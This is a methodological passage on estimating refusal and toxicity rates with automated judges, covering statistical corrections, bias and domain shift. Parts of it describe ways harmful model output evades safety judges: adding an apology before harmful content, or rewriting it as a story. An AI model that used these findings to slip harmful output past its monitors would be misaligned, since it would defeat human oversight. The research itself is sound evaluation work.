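No threshold gives the right rate in both cases. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones, and that the two kinds of error cancel out at a single point:

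true rate at which errors cancel = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

At a threshold of 0.5, this rate is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. Models on either side of it look more alike than they are. In the table, a true gap of 40 percentage points between two models appears as 32.

### How many labels are enough

The 95% margin of error for a sensitivity s measured on n true refusals is about 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). Turning this around gives the number of true refusals needed for a chosen margin:

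| True sensitivity | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 138 | 384 |
| 80% | 61 | 246 | 683 |
| 70% | 81 | 323 | 896 |

These counts include only refusals, so if one response in ten is a refusal, finding 138 of them takes a random sample of nearly 1,400 responses. Specificity needs the same calculation for responses that aren't refusals, which are usually easier to find. Balanced sampling reduces the total sample needed, but the weights make the margins wider than this formula gives.

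If a check of n responses finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For instance, the human check of 100 GPT-5-nano responses in the hate speech study by Becker and colleagues found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

The table applies to each model separately. Alnasser and colleagues labelled 320 responses, or about 23 per model, which is enough to describe the judge's average performance but not to show whether it is less accurate on one model than another. Quan and colleagues labelled only about six per model. In a study of many models, it may be better to label enough responses from only the few models that matter most to the conclusion.

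### A judge that passed one check and failed another

Even a careful check of a judge in one study may not apply to the next. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) measured the political leanings of language models. They asked models to respond to the 62 statements in the Political Compass test, an online questionnaire, and used *bart-large-mnli* to score each response with the labels "agree" and "disagree".

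Three graduate students labelled 110 responses to check the judge. They found a clear stance in 80, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, and the judge classified 97% of those 80 correctly. Feng and colleagues concluded that the judge was reliable.

The 97% accuracy covers only the 80 responses with a clear stance. The other 30 had no clear stance, so neither of the judge's two labels could be correct for them. Across all 110 responses, the judge was right about 78, or 71%. Even for the clear responses, a sample of 80 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 91% to 99%.

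Feng and colleagues tried to deal with unclear responses. The judge's confidence averaged 0.76 on these and 0.90 on clear ones, so they discarded every response that scored below 0.9. But this cut-off must also remove some clear responses, since their average is only 0.90, and the averages don't show how many unclear ones would pass it.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tried the same approach in a study of 88,110 responses from 11 models. Two of them independently labelled 264 responses as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated, with a kappa of 0.68, and settled their differences by discussion. They found the zero-shot judge unsatisfactory on these responses. One of them then labelled another 1,320 responses, four for every combination of model and prompt format, to fine-tune a classifier. At a confidence cut-off of 0.9, the fine-tuned classifier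 had a macro F1 of 0.93, about double the zero-shot judge's, and about five times as many responses passed the cut-off.

The difference most likely comes from the share of responses without a stance. Of the 182 test responses that passed the fine-tuned classifier's cut-off, people had labelled nearly half as neutral (46) or unrelated (42). Feng and colleagues' accuracy figure excludes such responses. If the zero-shot judge still had only two labels in the second study, it would have scored zero on the neutral and unrelated classes, and its macro F1 could not have exceeded 0.5. The reported doubling implies it scored about 0.47. It may therefore have separated agreement from disagreement fairly well but still been unfit for a task with four labels.

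The responses also differed. Faulborn and colleagues drew statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, an academic survey of public attitudes. They used three versions of each statement, including one rewritten to reflect the opposite political side, and ten ways of asking for a response. Moving a stance judge to another language, as researchers have done with Pakistani languages, changes even more.

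The fine-tuned classifier's F1 of 0.93 describes only the 69% of test responses that passed the cut-off. In the full dataset, the cut-off removed about a third of responses and affected models without chat training more than others. The remaining responses were easy for the classifier to label, so they may not represent each model fairly.

A high F1 also doesn't guarantee an accurate balance between labels. These counts follow from the precision and recall that Faulborn and colleagues report:

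| Label | People | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 55 | 51 |
| Disagree | 39 | 44 |
| Neutral | 46 | 41 |
| Unrelated | 42 | 46 |

People found 16 more agreements than disagreements, while the classifier found only seven more. The study's measure of political bias depends on the difference between agreements and disagreements. The numbers are small, so the classifier's error may be partly due to chance, but they show how a classifier can label most responses correctly and still produce a misleading result.

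### Deriving the correction

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, simple algebra can correct the rate it reports. The responses it flags are a mixture of refusals it caught and other responses it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

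Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges. It works for any judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict.

The string-matching check by Quan and colleagues makes a convenient example. String matching had an observed rate of 28.5%, a sensitivity of 56.4% (53 of 94 refusals) and a specificity of 96.2% (102 of 106 other responses). The corrected rate is:

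(0.285 + 0.962 − 1) / (0.564 + 0.962 − 1) = 0.47

This exactly matches the true rate of 47%, but the match doesn't show that the correction works. The error rates come from the same 200 responses, so the formula only reverses the arithmetic that produced the observed rate. The correction becomes informative when someone applies these error rates to unlabelled responses.

Suppose string matching flags 20% of 10,000 new responses, and its error rates are the same as before. The corrected rate is 31%. Its uncertainty comes from three places, each with its own term in the variance:

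variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, n the number of new responses, t the corrected rate, a the sensitivity and b the specificity. The labelled sample contains m₁ refusals and m₀ other responses. The 95% interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance, which gives 23% to 39%. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for limited samples, which make the interval about 22% to 38%.

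An interval that ignores the judge's errors would run from 19.2% to 20.8%, which is much narrower but doesn't contain the corrected rate. When Lee and colleagues simulated an imperfect judge 10,000 times, such intervals almost never contained the true rate unless that rate was close to the point where the errors cancel out. Their corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

### When hand labelling alone is better

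The correction can remove more precision than the judge adds. Labelling a random sample of 200 of the new responses and ignoring string matching would give a margin of error of about 6.4 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the corrected rate.

Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both before its corrected rate can be more precise than the same number of human labels used alone. At 90%, the corrected rate is more precise only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. For a model that refuses 5% of prompts, human labels alone therefore give a more precise estimate than even a fairly good judge, unless the researcher uses a more efficient correction.

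None of the seven LLM judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two responses, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closest. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough, so the result depends on both the task and the judge.

Lee and colleagues also estimate that about 200 labels can produce an interval less than 10 points wide. But they assume a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and an observed rate of 30%, which give a corrected rate of exactly zero. The interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. With the same judge and an observed rate of 50%, 200 labels divided equally between the two classes would give an interval about 21 points wide.

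Their method for dividing the labels more efficiently starts with about ten of each class. If the judge is fairly accurate, the best ratio of non-refusals to refusals is approximately:

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

For an observed rate of 20%, a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 80%, the labelled sample should contain twice as many non-refusals as refusals. Researchers don't know the true classes before labelling, so in practice they have to aim for this ratio by choosing how many flagged and unflagged responses to label, and then reweight the sample.

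### Why each model needs its own error rates

A single correction for all models assumes that the judge is equally accurate on each of them. Suppose two models both refuse 300 of 1,000 prompts. Model A apologises in most of its refusals, while Model B often writes "I'm not going to help with this", which the judge tends to miss:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate | 30.0% | 30.0% |
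| Judge's sensitivity | 95% | 60% |
| Judge's specificity | 98% | 98% |
| Observed refusal rate | 29.9% | 19.4% |
| Corrected with pooled sensitivity (77.5%) | 37.0% | 23.0% |
| Corrected with each model's own sensitivity | 30.0% | 30.0% |

The judge makes two identical rates appear about 10 percentage points apart. The pooled correction widens this gap to 14 points because it divides the gap by J, which is less than 1. Only correcting each rate with its own error rates removes the gap.

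Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure in real data. Two LLM judges marked the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction with shared error rates made this wrong result look more certain, putting Gemma 33 points behind with an interval of 19 to 49 points.

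The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting the two models' rates separately removed the confident error, but the interval for the estimated difference then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. The formula divides by J, and when J is close to zero the labelled sample can't measure it accurately enough.

Checking whether J differs between models is useful, but finding no clear difference doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will compare them correctly. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in J, and the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. When two models are nearly tied, even a small difference in the judge's errors can wrongly make one look better.

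Quan and colleagues simulated their refusal judge's errors. They randomly changed its labels according to the error rates from their 200 labelled responses, recalculated the final results and repeated this 10,000 times. The share of requests that led to a plausible toxic protein moved by at most 1.5 percentage points for each model they show. This is a useful test of random error, but it applies the same error rates to all 32 models and treats those rates as exact. If the judge is much worse on one model, that model's result could be further off.

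### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the responses, and the researcher adds the average difference between the human and judge labels to the judge's overall rate:

estimate = judge's rate on all other responses + average of (human label − judge label) on the sample

A label is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. In a paper comparing several corrections, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance, which amounts to:

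variance = p(1 − p)/n + (variance of the differences)/m

Here n is the number of responses with only judge labels and m is the number that people labelled.

Suppose a judge flags 20% of 10,000 responses as refusals, and people label another 200 drawn at random from the same set. They find 60 refusals. The judge caught 38 of these and flagged four other responses by mistake. The human rate in the sample is 30% and the judge's is 21%, so the average difference is 9 points. Adding this to the judge's 20% gives an estimate of 29%. The differences are +1 for the 22 missed refusals, −1 for the four false alarms and 0 for the rest, so their variance is 0.122. The margin of error is 4.9 points.

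A refinement called PPI++ reduces the weight on the judge when it is less accurate:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all other responses − judge's rate on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best λ in this example is about 0.75. These are the results of each method on the same data:

| Method | Estimated refusal rate | Margin of error |
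|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 20.0% | ±0.8 points |
| Human labels alone | 30.0% | ±6.4 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 28.3% | ±6.7 points |
| PPI | 29.0% | ±4.9 points |
| PPI++ | 29.2% | ±4.7 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI always has a smaller variance than the correction by sensitivity and specificity, and that no standard method does better than PPI++ for yes-or-no labels. PPI++ also works better with a poor judge. As J falls towards zero, the best λ does too, so the estimate relies more on the human labels instead of becoming unstable. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

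### When each method is safe to use

PPI requires the labelled responses to be a random sample of those in the study. Suppose a judge for refusals has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and a researcher reuses labels from an older set in which half the responses were refusals. The judge flagged 42.5% of that set, which is 7.5 points below the true rate. In the new set, 10% of responses are refusals and the judge flags 12.5%. PPI would add those 7.5 points and give 20%, twice the true rate. Correcting for sensitivity and specificity instead would give exactly 10%.

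Lee and colleagues prefer that correction for this reason. It remains valid when the share of refusals changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. But a new model, prompt set or language can change the error rates too, as Fiedler's comparison shows. PPI++ is usually the better choice when there are fresh random labels for each model. Reusing old labels requires the correction Lee and colleagues prefer, plus a small check that the judge's error rates still apply.

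Design-based correction extends PPI to samples in which some responses had a higher chance of selection than others. It divides each difference by the chance that the researcher would select that response for labelling:

estimate = judge's rate on all N responses + (1/N) × sum of [(human label − judge label) / chance of selection]

In the earlier balanced sample, flagged responses had a 1 in 5 chance of selection and unflagged ones had a 1 in 45 chance, so each false alarm represents 5 responses and each missed refusal represents 45. We therefore subtract 100 from the judge's count of 1,000 refusals for the 20 false alarms and add 450 for the 10 missed refusals. The corrected count is 1,350, or 13.5%, which matches the rate from the reweighted table.

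The interval is based on the variance of the estimated rate, which is the sum of w² × r(1 − r)/m over the groups, where w is a group's share of the dataset, r is its human refusal rate and m is the number of its responses that people labelled. For the balanced sample, the margin is 2.7 points, so the interval runs from 10.8% to 16.2%. This method makes no assumption about the judge's errors, but every response must have a known, nonzero chance of selection, which rules out picking interesting examples by hand.

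Evaluators can also group responses by the judge's confidence. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) divided responses into equally large groups this way, estimated the failure rate in each, and combined the estimates, weighted by group size. Grouping by confidence makes sense because a judge's errors tend to concentrate in its uncertain cases.

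### Small samples and uncertain human labels

The accuracy of a correction depends on the human labels used to estimate the judge's error rates. If a judge catches seven of ten labelled refusals, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. With an observed rate of 20% and a specificity of 95%, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from 18% to 43%. A corrected rate below zero means the judge flagged fewer responses than its estimated false alarm rate alone would produce, so either the sample was too small or the error rates do not apply to these responses.

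Shen and colleagues designed their method for small samples. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts each error rate to a plausible range calculated from the labelled responses. The range narrows as more labels become available. This restriction makes the estimates more stable but can introduce some bias. The version without confidence groups reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that don't use groups, and the version with groups reduced it by up to about 30%. The method helps when the sample is small, but it doesn't replace collecting more labels.

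Disagreement between people is harder to correct for, because every formula above treats the human label as the truth. Quan and colleagues' annotators disagreed on 9.5% of responses before discussing them. Depending on how they settled those cases, the "true" refusal rate could have moved by as much as 9.5 percentage points. None of the intervals above include this uncertainty. A simple way to show it is to calculate and report the corrected rate separately for each person's labels. If the two rates lead to different conclusions, the labelling rule needs more work.

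### What to report

Fiedler recommends that papers state whether a rate comes from the judge's raw labels or from a correction, and give the details that readers need to assess it. For a refusal study, these would include:

- the correction used, the number of human labels and whether they came from each model or from a shared sample;
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals;
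- the difference in J between models, with its interval, if the study compares them;
- an interval for every rate, with a statement of which sources of error it includes.

A bootstrap can produce all these intervals. The researcher draws many samples from the data, with replacement, and repeats the whole calculation for each one. Labelled and unlabelled responses should be drawn separately so that the interval reflects the size of both sets. To compare two models, the researcher should draw prompts and keep both models' responses to each prompt together, because some prompts lead most models to refuse.

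If J is low or clearly differs between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result. For example, a study might report that both models refuse between a quarter and a half of the prompts, without saying which refuses more.

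## Where scores fail on unfamiliar kinds of text

A judge's measured error rates apply only to text like the text it was tested on. Researchers use the term "domain shift" when the responses differ from that text or from the judge's training data.

A classifier learns whatever cues predict the label in its training examples. In news comments, "kill" and "idiot" are often signs of abuse, but in a chatbot's answer, "kill" may be the command that stops a frozen program, and "idiot" may come from the title of a Russian novel. A classifier trained on comments may therefore score harmless answers as toxic. It may also miss contempt that a chatbot expresses in polite, well-organised prose, because it has mostly seen such prose in harmless text.

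Domain shift can change a judge's sensitivity and specificity, so a correction that uses old error rates can make the result worse.

### Tests on conversations with chatbots

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that toxicity classifiers can fail on chatbot prompts. It used 10,166 prompts that people had typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna, about 7% of which were toxic. At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective found only 2.7% of the toxic prompts, and OpenAI's moderation service found 11.7%. HateBERT, a BERT model adapted to abusive language, found 77.3%, but only 6.3% of the prompts it flagged were toxic, a lower share than random flagging would give.

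Many of the toxic prompts were friendly-sounding questions or instructions. About a quarter were jailbreaks, which may contain no rude words, but Perspective also detected only about 3% of the other toxic prompts. This was partly because the threshold of 0.7 was far too high for this kind of text. In a trial, discarding every prompt that scored below about 0.04 lost only one of 48 toxic prompts, so the scores did contain useful information.

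To test the effect of training data, Lin and colleagues trained the same RoBERTa design on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4% |
| ToxiGen | 20.4% | 61.3% | 30.5% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 36.9% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| Abuse aimed at older chatbots | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6% |
| Six older datasets combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7% |
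| ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1% |

The most useful of the six older datasets was the one containing abuse directed at older chatbots. Training on it alone worked better than training on all six combined.

These results are for users' prompts, so they don't measure Perspective's recall on responses. In the HateBench study, Perspective detected about 87% of hateful chatbot responses. *Optimus* (2025), a paper on toxicity in conversational AI, reports average F1 scores of 70% for Perspective and 74.5% for OpenAI's service. Even within conversational AI, performance varies greatly with the text and the definition of toxicity.

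*WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the safety classifier of that name, tested moderation tools on four sets of model responses. Average F1 for detecting harmful responses was 23.2% for OpenAI's service, 62.4% for the first Llama Guard, 82.0% for GPT-4 and 82.4% for WildGuard. OpenAI's service probably scored lower partly because its fixed categories may not cover every harm in those datasets. On prompts, the same service scored 79.0% on OpenAI's own test set but 25.4% on ToxicChat. A tool's score on its developer's own benchmark can therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform on other datasets.

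Newer versions of a classifier do not always do better on unfamiliar text. The first three versions of Llama Guard scored 67.2%, 94.0% and 98.9% on HarmBench's harmful prompts, but 61.6%, 47.1% and 53.1% on ToxicChat, according to *WildGuard* and *GuardReasoner* (2025).

The training data often matters more than the type of model. WildGuard's developers tried several base models and found only small differences between them. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that an encoder with ordinary training matched or beat a safety model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

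An LLM judge can instead follow a definition written for the new text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) gave eight LLMs such a definition and tested them on 766 social media posts about AI, 112 of which people had labelled toxic. GPT-5.4-mini agreed most closely with the human labels (kappa = 0.72).

### Identity, dialect and tone

Some errors recur across many classifiers. The first example below comes from Jigsaw's own tests, and the others are invented:

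| Kind of text | Example | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of an identity | "I am a gay man" | False alarm |
| African-American English | "He be working late" | False alarm |
| Reclaimed slur | "We're queer and proud of it" | False alarm |
| Counterspeech | "Calling refugees vermin is cruel" | False alarm |
| Implicit hate | "Some people will never belong in a civilised country" | Miss |
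| Political incivility | "My opponent would sell this country for a donation" | Often a miss |

The identity error probably arises because words such as "gay" appeared often in abusive training comments. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, reports ToxiGen's finding that this reliance on identity words led detectors both to flag harmless sentences about minorities and to miss subtle hate. A chatbot that often discusses minority groups could therefore get a higher toxicity rate than one that avoids the subject, even if it treats them with more respect.

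*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were written in African-American English. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found bias against the dialect in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets. Both studies used tweets, but the same error could affect a study of whether chatbots respond differently to users who write in the dialect. If a model adopts the user's style, its responses may get higher toxicity scores for that reason alone.

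Some of this bias comes from the people who labelled the training data. When Sap and colleagues told annotators that a tweet was in African-American English, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Human labels collected without that information could share the classifier's bias, so neither a high kappa nor a corrected rate would reveal it. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to recognise toxicity while ignoring signs of the dialect, which substantially reduced false alarms on African-American English with little effect on overall performance.

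Reclaimed slurs and counterspeech cause false alarms because a classifier may react to an offensive word regardless of how the writer uses it. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective over-flagged LGBTQ users' reclaimed slurs, and a 2024 study by Gligorić and colleagues in which language models misclassified counterspeech as hate. Goldzycher and Schneider's results on counterspeech showed that entailment models have the same weakness.

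Classifiers make the opposite error on implicit hate, whose meaning depends on background knowledge, and they can miss other implicit harms too. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) examined more than 3,900 interactions with Comment Robert, a chatbot that responds to posts on the Chinese platform Weibo. Perspective gave the chatbot's replies low toxicity and insult scores on average. The researchers then read a sample, focusing on cases where users had been upset, and found harmful jokes that Perspective had missed. In one, a user complained that someone had confiscated their razor blades, and the chatbot cheerfully suggested another means of self-harm.

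Sentiment scores were also misleading, because users found some positively worded replies sarcastic or dismissive. The study doesn't estimate how common these errors were, and the replies were in Chinese, which may have contributed to the errors. But it shows that a low average toxicity score can hide serious cases.

Toxicity scores also measure political incivility poorly. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Gervais, Dye and Chin, who compared Perspective's scores with human labels of incivility in congressional tweets. Even at the best threshold, F1 was only 0.33. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, also found Perspective inadequate for measuring incivility in news. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot writes uncivil campaign speeches needs a judge designed for incivility.

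### Disclaimers and safety lectures

A chatbot may apologise or warn the user before supplying harmful material. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether such openings influence LLM judges. They copied responses from several models and changed each copy only by adding an opening such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." Eleven judges then compared each response with its copy and chose the safer one or rated them equally safe.

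Nine of the 11 models preferred the version with the apology. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apology in a share of pairs 97 percentage points higher than the share in which it preferred the original. The difference was 83 points for GPT-4o and 67 for Claude 3 Haiku. Command R Plus was almost unaffected (−2 points), and Command R preferred the original (−49 points).

The effect was smaller when the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 points, but by more than two points for nine judges. The judges were models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be more robust.

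Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that an apology in a response could mislead even judges that agreed with human labels. If most safe responses in a test set contain apologies, a judge that looks only for apologies will match the human labels most of the time. But it will wrongly rate as safe a response that apologises before giving harmful instructions.

Disclaimers can also inflate a refusal rate. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of how models respond to cybersecurity requests, detected refusals with a phrase list that included ethical disclaimers and warnings about misuse. On 200 responses, the list's labels agreed with the human majority 80% of the time (kappa 0.60), and the list flagged more refusals than people did. One pattern matched phrases such as "potentially malicious", so it would also match a helpful answer about inspecting a potentially malicious file. The list therefore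 probably does worse on cybersecurity than on most other subjects.

An early classifier built by *WildGuard*'s developers had a similar problem. Most of the kinds of response it mislabelled were helpful answers with caveats or warnings, so the developers added synthetic examples of these to the training data.

A written rule can settle how to count such responses. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) instructed its LLM judge to count a disclaimer followed by the requested harmful content as compliance, and to count a response that stays on topic but omits the usable details as a refusal. The second part of this rule would be wrong for a study that treats partial help as a separate category.

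Toxicity classifiers are likely to flag safety lectures wrongly because the lectures name the behaviour they condemn. "It's never acceptable to call someone worthless", for example, contains an insult but rejects it. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) found that Perspective classified only 0.3% of cases correctly in a test set built around negated toxic phrases. The set was designed to expose this weakness, so the figure doesn't measure Perspective's accuracy on ordinary text. This result and the errors on counterspeech suggest that a chatbot could get a higher toxicity score by explaining why it won't insult someone. It is less clear how often this happens with full-length chatbot answers.

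### Stories and long answers

Changing a response's style can change a judge's verdict even when the harmful content stays the same. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a news report and a story. A person labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels and agreed with at least 99% of them. These are the numbers of harmful responses, out of 50, that four safety judges missed:

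| Judge | Original | Bullet list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Three of the judges missed more harmful responses in story form than in the original style. Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer in story form, but it wrongly flagged nine harmless responses, compared with six in the original style. Bullet lists made little difference. With only 50 harmful responses, small changes could be chance, but the HarmBench classifier missed three times as many in story form.

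Role-play can also produce false alarms. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, found that the judge PolyGuard flagged nearly all the safe responses in several role-play formats. A model that stays harmless while playing a villain could therefore look dangerous. The study also describes judges that relied on the apparent task, such as translation, instead of what the response said.

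Phrase lists can mistake long answers for refusals because a longer text gives a listed phrase more chances to appear. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a person checked 67 responses that a phrase list had flagged as refusals, without seeing which model wrote them or which phrase matched. All 54 responses that opened with the phrase were refusals, but four of the 13 with the phrase further in were instead substantive answers of about 500 to 1,350 characters.

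Overall, 94% of flagged responses were actual refusals, but Gemma 3 and Mistral had one flagged response each, and both were false alarms. The list therefore suggested that these models sometimes refused, although the check confirmed no refusals from either. The check covered only flagged responses, so it doesn't show how many refusals the list missed.

Long answers can also exceed a classifier's input limit, in which case it never sees the end.

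### Visible reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before the answer. The reasoning may consider a harmful plan and reject it, or work out dangerous details that the final answer omits. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningShield*, compared how well moderation tools detect harm in each part. Three experts labelled 800 answers and 800 reasoning texts from four models, with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72. These are some of the F1 scores, with answers first and reasoning second:

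| Judge | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 45.3% → 23.0% | 34.9% → 18.9% | 44.7% → 29.3% |
| WildGuard | 53.9% → 21.4% | 65.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 53.4% |
| OpenAI moderation | 21.3% → 3.5% | 43.6% → 37.1% | 57.9% → 52.3% |

In the paper's results for six judges on three models, F1 was lower on reasoning than on final answers in all 18 comparisons, by 0.2 to 35.2 percentage points. One explanation is that a safe conclusion misleads judges into overlooking harm in the middle of the reasoning. The judges also scored poorly on final answers, so removing the reasoning would not make them reliable.

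Training on the kind of text being scored also helped. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 7,000 labelled examples of reasoning reached an F1 of 91.8% on a separate test set, about 36 points above Llama Guard 4.

Visible reasoning could mislead a zero-shot refusal judge, although none of the evidence above shows how it affects one. A model may write "I should refuse this" in its reasoning and then help in its answer. If the premise includes both parts, the judge could label the response a refusal. Most providers return the reasoning separately or mark where it ends, so researchers can score each part on its own. Scoring the answer measures what the model finally gave the user, but the reasoning also matters if users can read it.

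### Finding these failures in new data

Some patterns in the scores suggest a particular failure:

| Pattern | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral answers about one group get many toxicity flags | Identity terms | Change the group name and rescore |
| Longer answers have a higher refusal rate | Phrases inside helpful answers | Read matches that come after the first sentence |
| Users complain about answers with low toxicity scores | Implicit abuse or harmful jokes | Read those answers and a random sample of others |
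| Stories get fewer harm flags than plain answers | Sensitivity to style | Rewrite some answers and label them again |
| The refusal rate falls when the reasoning is removed | Refusals considered but not given | Compare labels for the answer alone |

Each pattern could also reflect real behaviour. A model may actually refuse more often in long answers, so researchers need to do the check before drawing a conclusion.

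The simplest check is to calculate error rates by type of response. People should assign the types without seeing the judge's labels. Here is an invented refusal judge on 400 responses:

| Type of response | Responses | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 240 | 2 | 1% |
| Plain refusal | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| Answer with a disclaimer | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Story | 20 | 5 | 25% |
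| All | 400 | 28 | 7% |

The judge would be useless for comparing medical answers that usually contain disclaimers, despite its overall accuracy of 93%. Rarer types of text need extra labels, because 18 errors in 40 responses gives an error rate of 45%, plus or minus about 15 points.

Paired tests isolate a single cause. Suppose a researcher takes 200 fully helpful answers, adds the same disclaimer to each and scores both versions. The judge changes 30 from "not refusal" to "refusal" and two the other way, a net shift of 28 out of 200, or 14 points. If b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction and n is the number of pairs, the margin of error is:

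margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives about 5 points. If one model adds such disclaimers to 60% of its answers and another to 10%, the judge's scores for them could differ by about 7 points even if neither refuses. The estimate assumes that the models' own disclaimers affect the scores as much as the added one did.

Pairs that differ only in a group name work in the same way, for both toxicity and sentiment. The sentence must still make sense after the change. For example, "She wore a hijab to the mosque" is not a fair test if the only edit is to call her Jewish. For dialect, fluent speakers should write or check the pairs, because replacing a few words may produce sentences that nobody would say.

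Some pairs of texts should get different labels. For example, "You are worthless" and "It's cruel to tell someone they are worthless" share an insult, but only the first is abusive. Researchers need these pairs as well as pairs whose labels should match, because a judge that labels every text harmless would pass every test that uses only matching pairs.

A second judge can help find errors that nobody thought to test for. It should work differently from the first and be trained on different data, which rules out pairing Detoxify with Perspective. A toxicity classifier and an LLM judge given a written definition of toxicity would be a better combination. Researchers can then read the responses where the two disagree and look for a common feature, such as quoted abuse or a disclaimer.

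*WildGuard*'s developers checked their human labels against GPT-4's and reread the cases where the two disagreed. This finds mistakes efficiently but favours GPT-4. If GPT-4 and the annotators made the same mistake, nobody reread that response, so GPT-4's score on the test set may be slightly too high. Rereading a random sample of the responses where they agree gives some chance of catching these shared mistakes.

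## Scoring responses in languages other than English

Researchers developed most of the judges described so far on English text. For responses in another language, they can take one of three routes:

- A multilingual NLI model scores the response in its original language, with a hypothesis in English or in the language of the response. This assumes that the model recognises entailment about as well in that language as in English.
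- A translation system turns the response into English, and an English judge scores the result. This assumes that the refusal, insult or tone survives translation.
- A classifier learns from labelled text in the language. This assumes that enough labelled text exists and that it resembles the responses.

A multilingual LLM judge needs neither translation nor training data, but a researcher still has to measure its accuracy in each language.

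### How entailment transfers between languages

A multilingual encoder learns from unlabelled text in many languages. It tends to give sentences with similar meanings similar representations, whatever their language. A final layer trained to detect entailment in English sentence pairs can therefore work on other languages, though usually less well.

Many multilingual NLI models also train on XNLI, which Conneau and colleagues published in 2018. It contains entailment pairs in English and 14 other languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Spanish, Swahili and Urdu. The pairs in the other languages are translated from English and keep the labels of the original pairs. Accuracy is usually highest in English and lowest in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Urdu. A model can also score text in languages outside XNLI, but then it relies entirely on what the encoder learned from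 unlabelled text.

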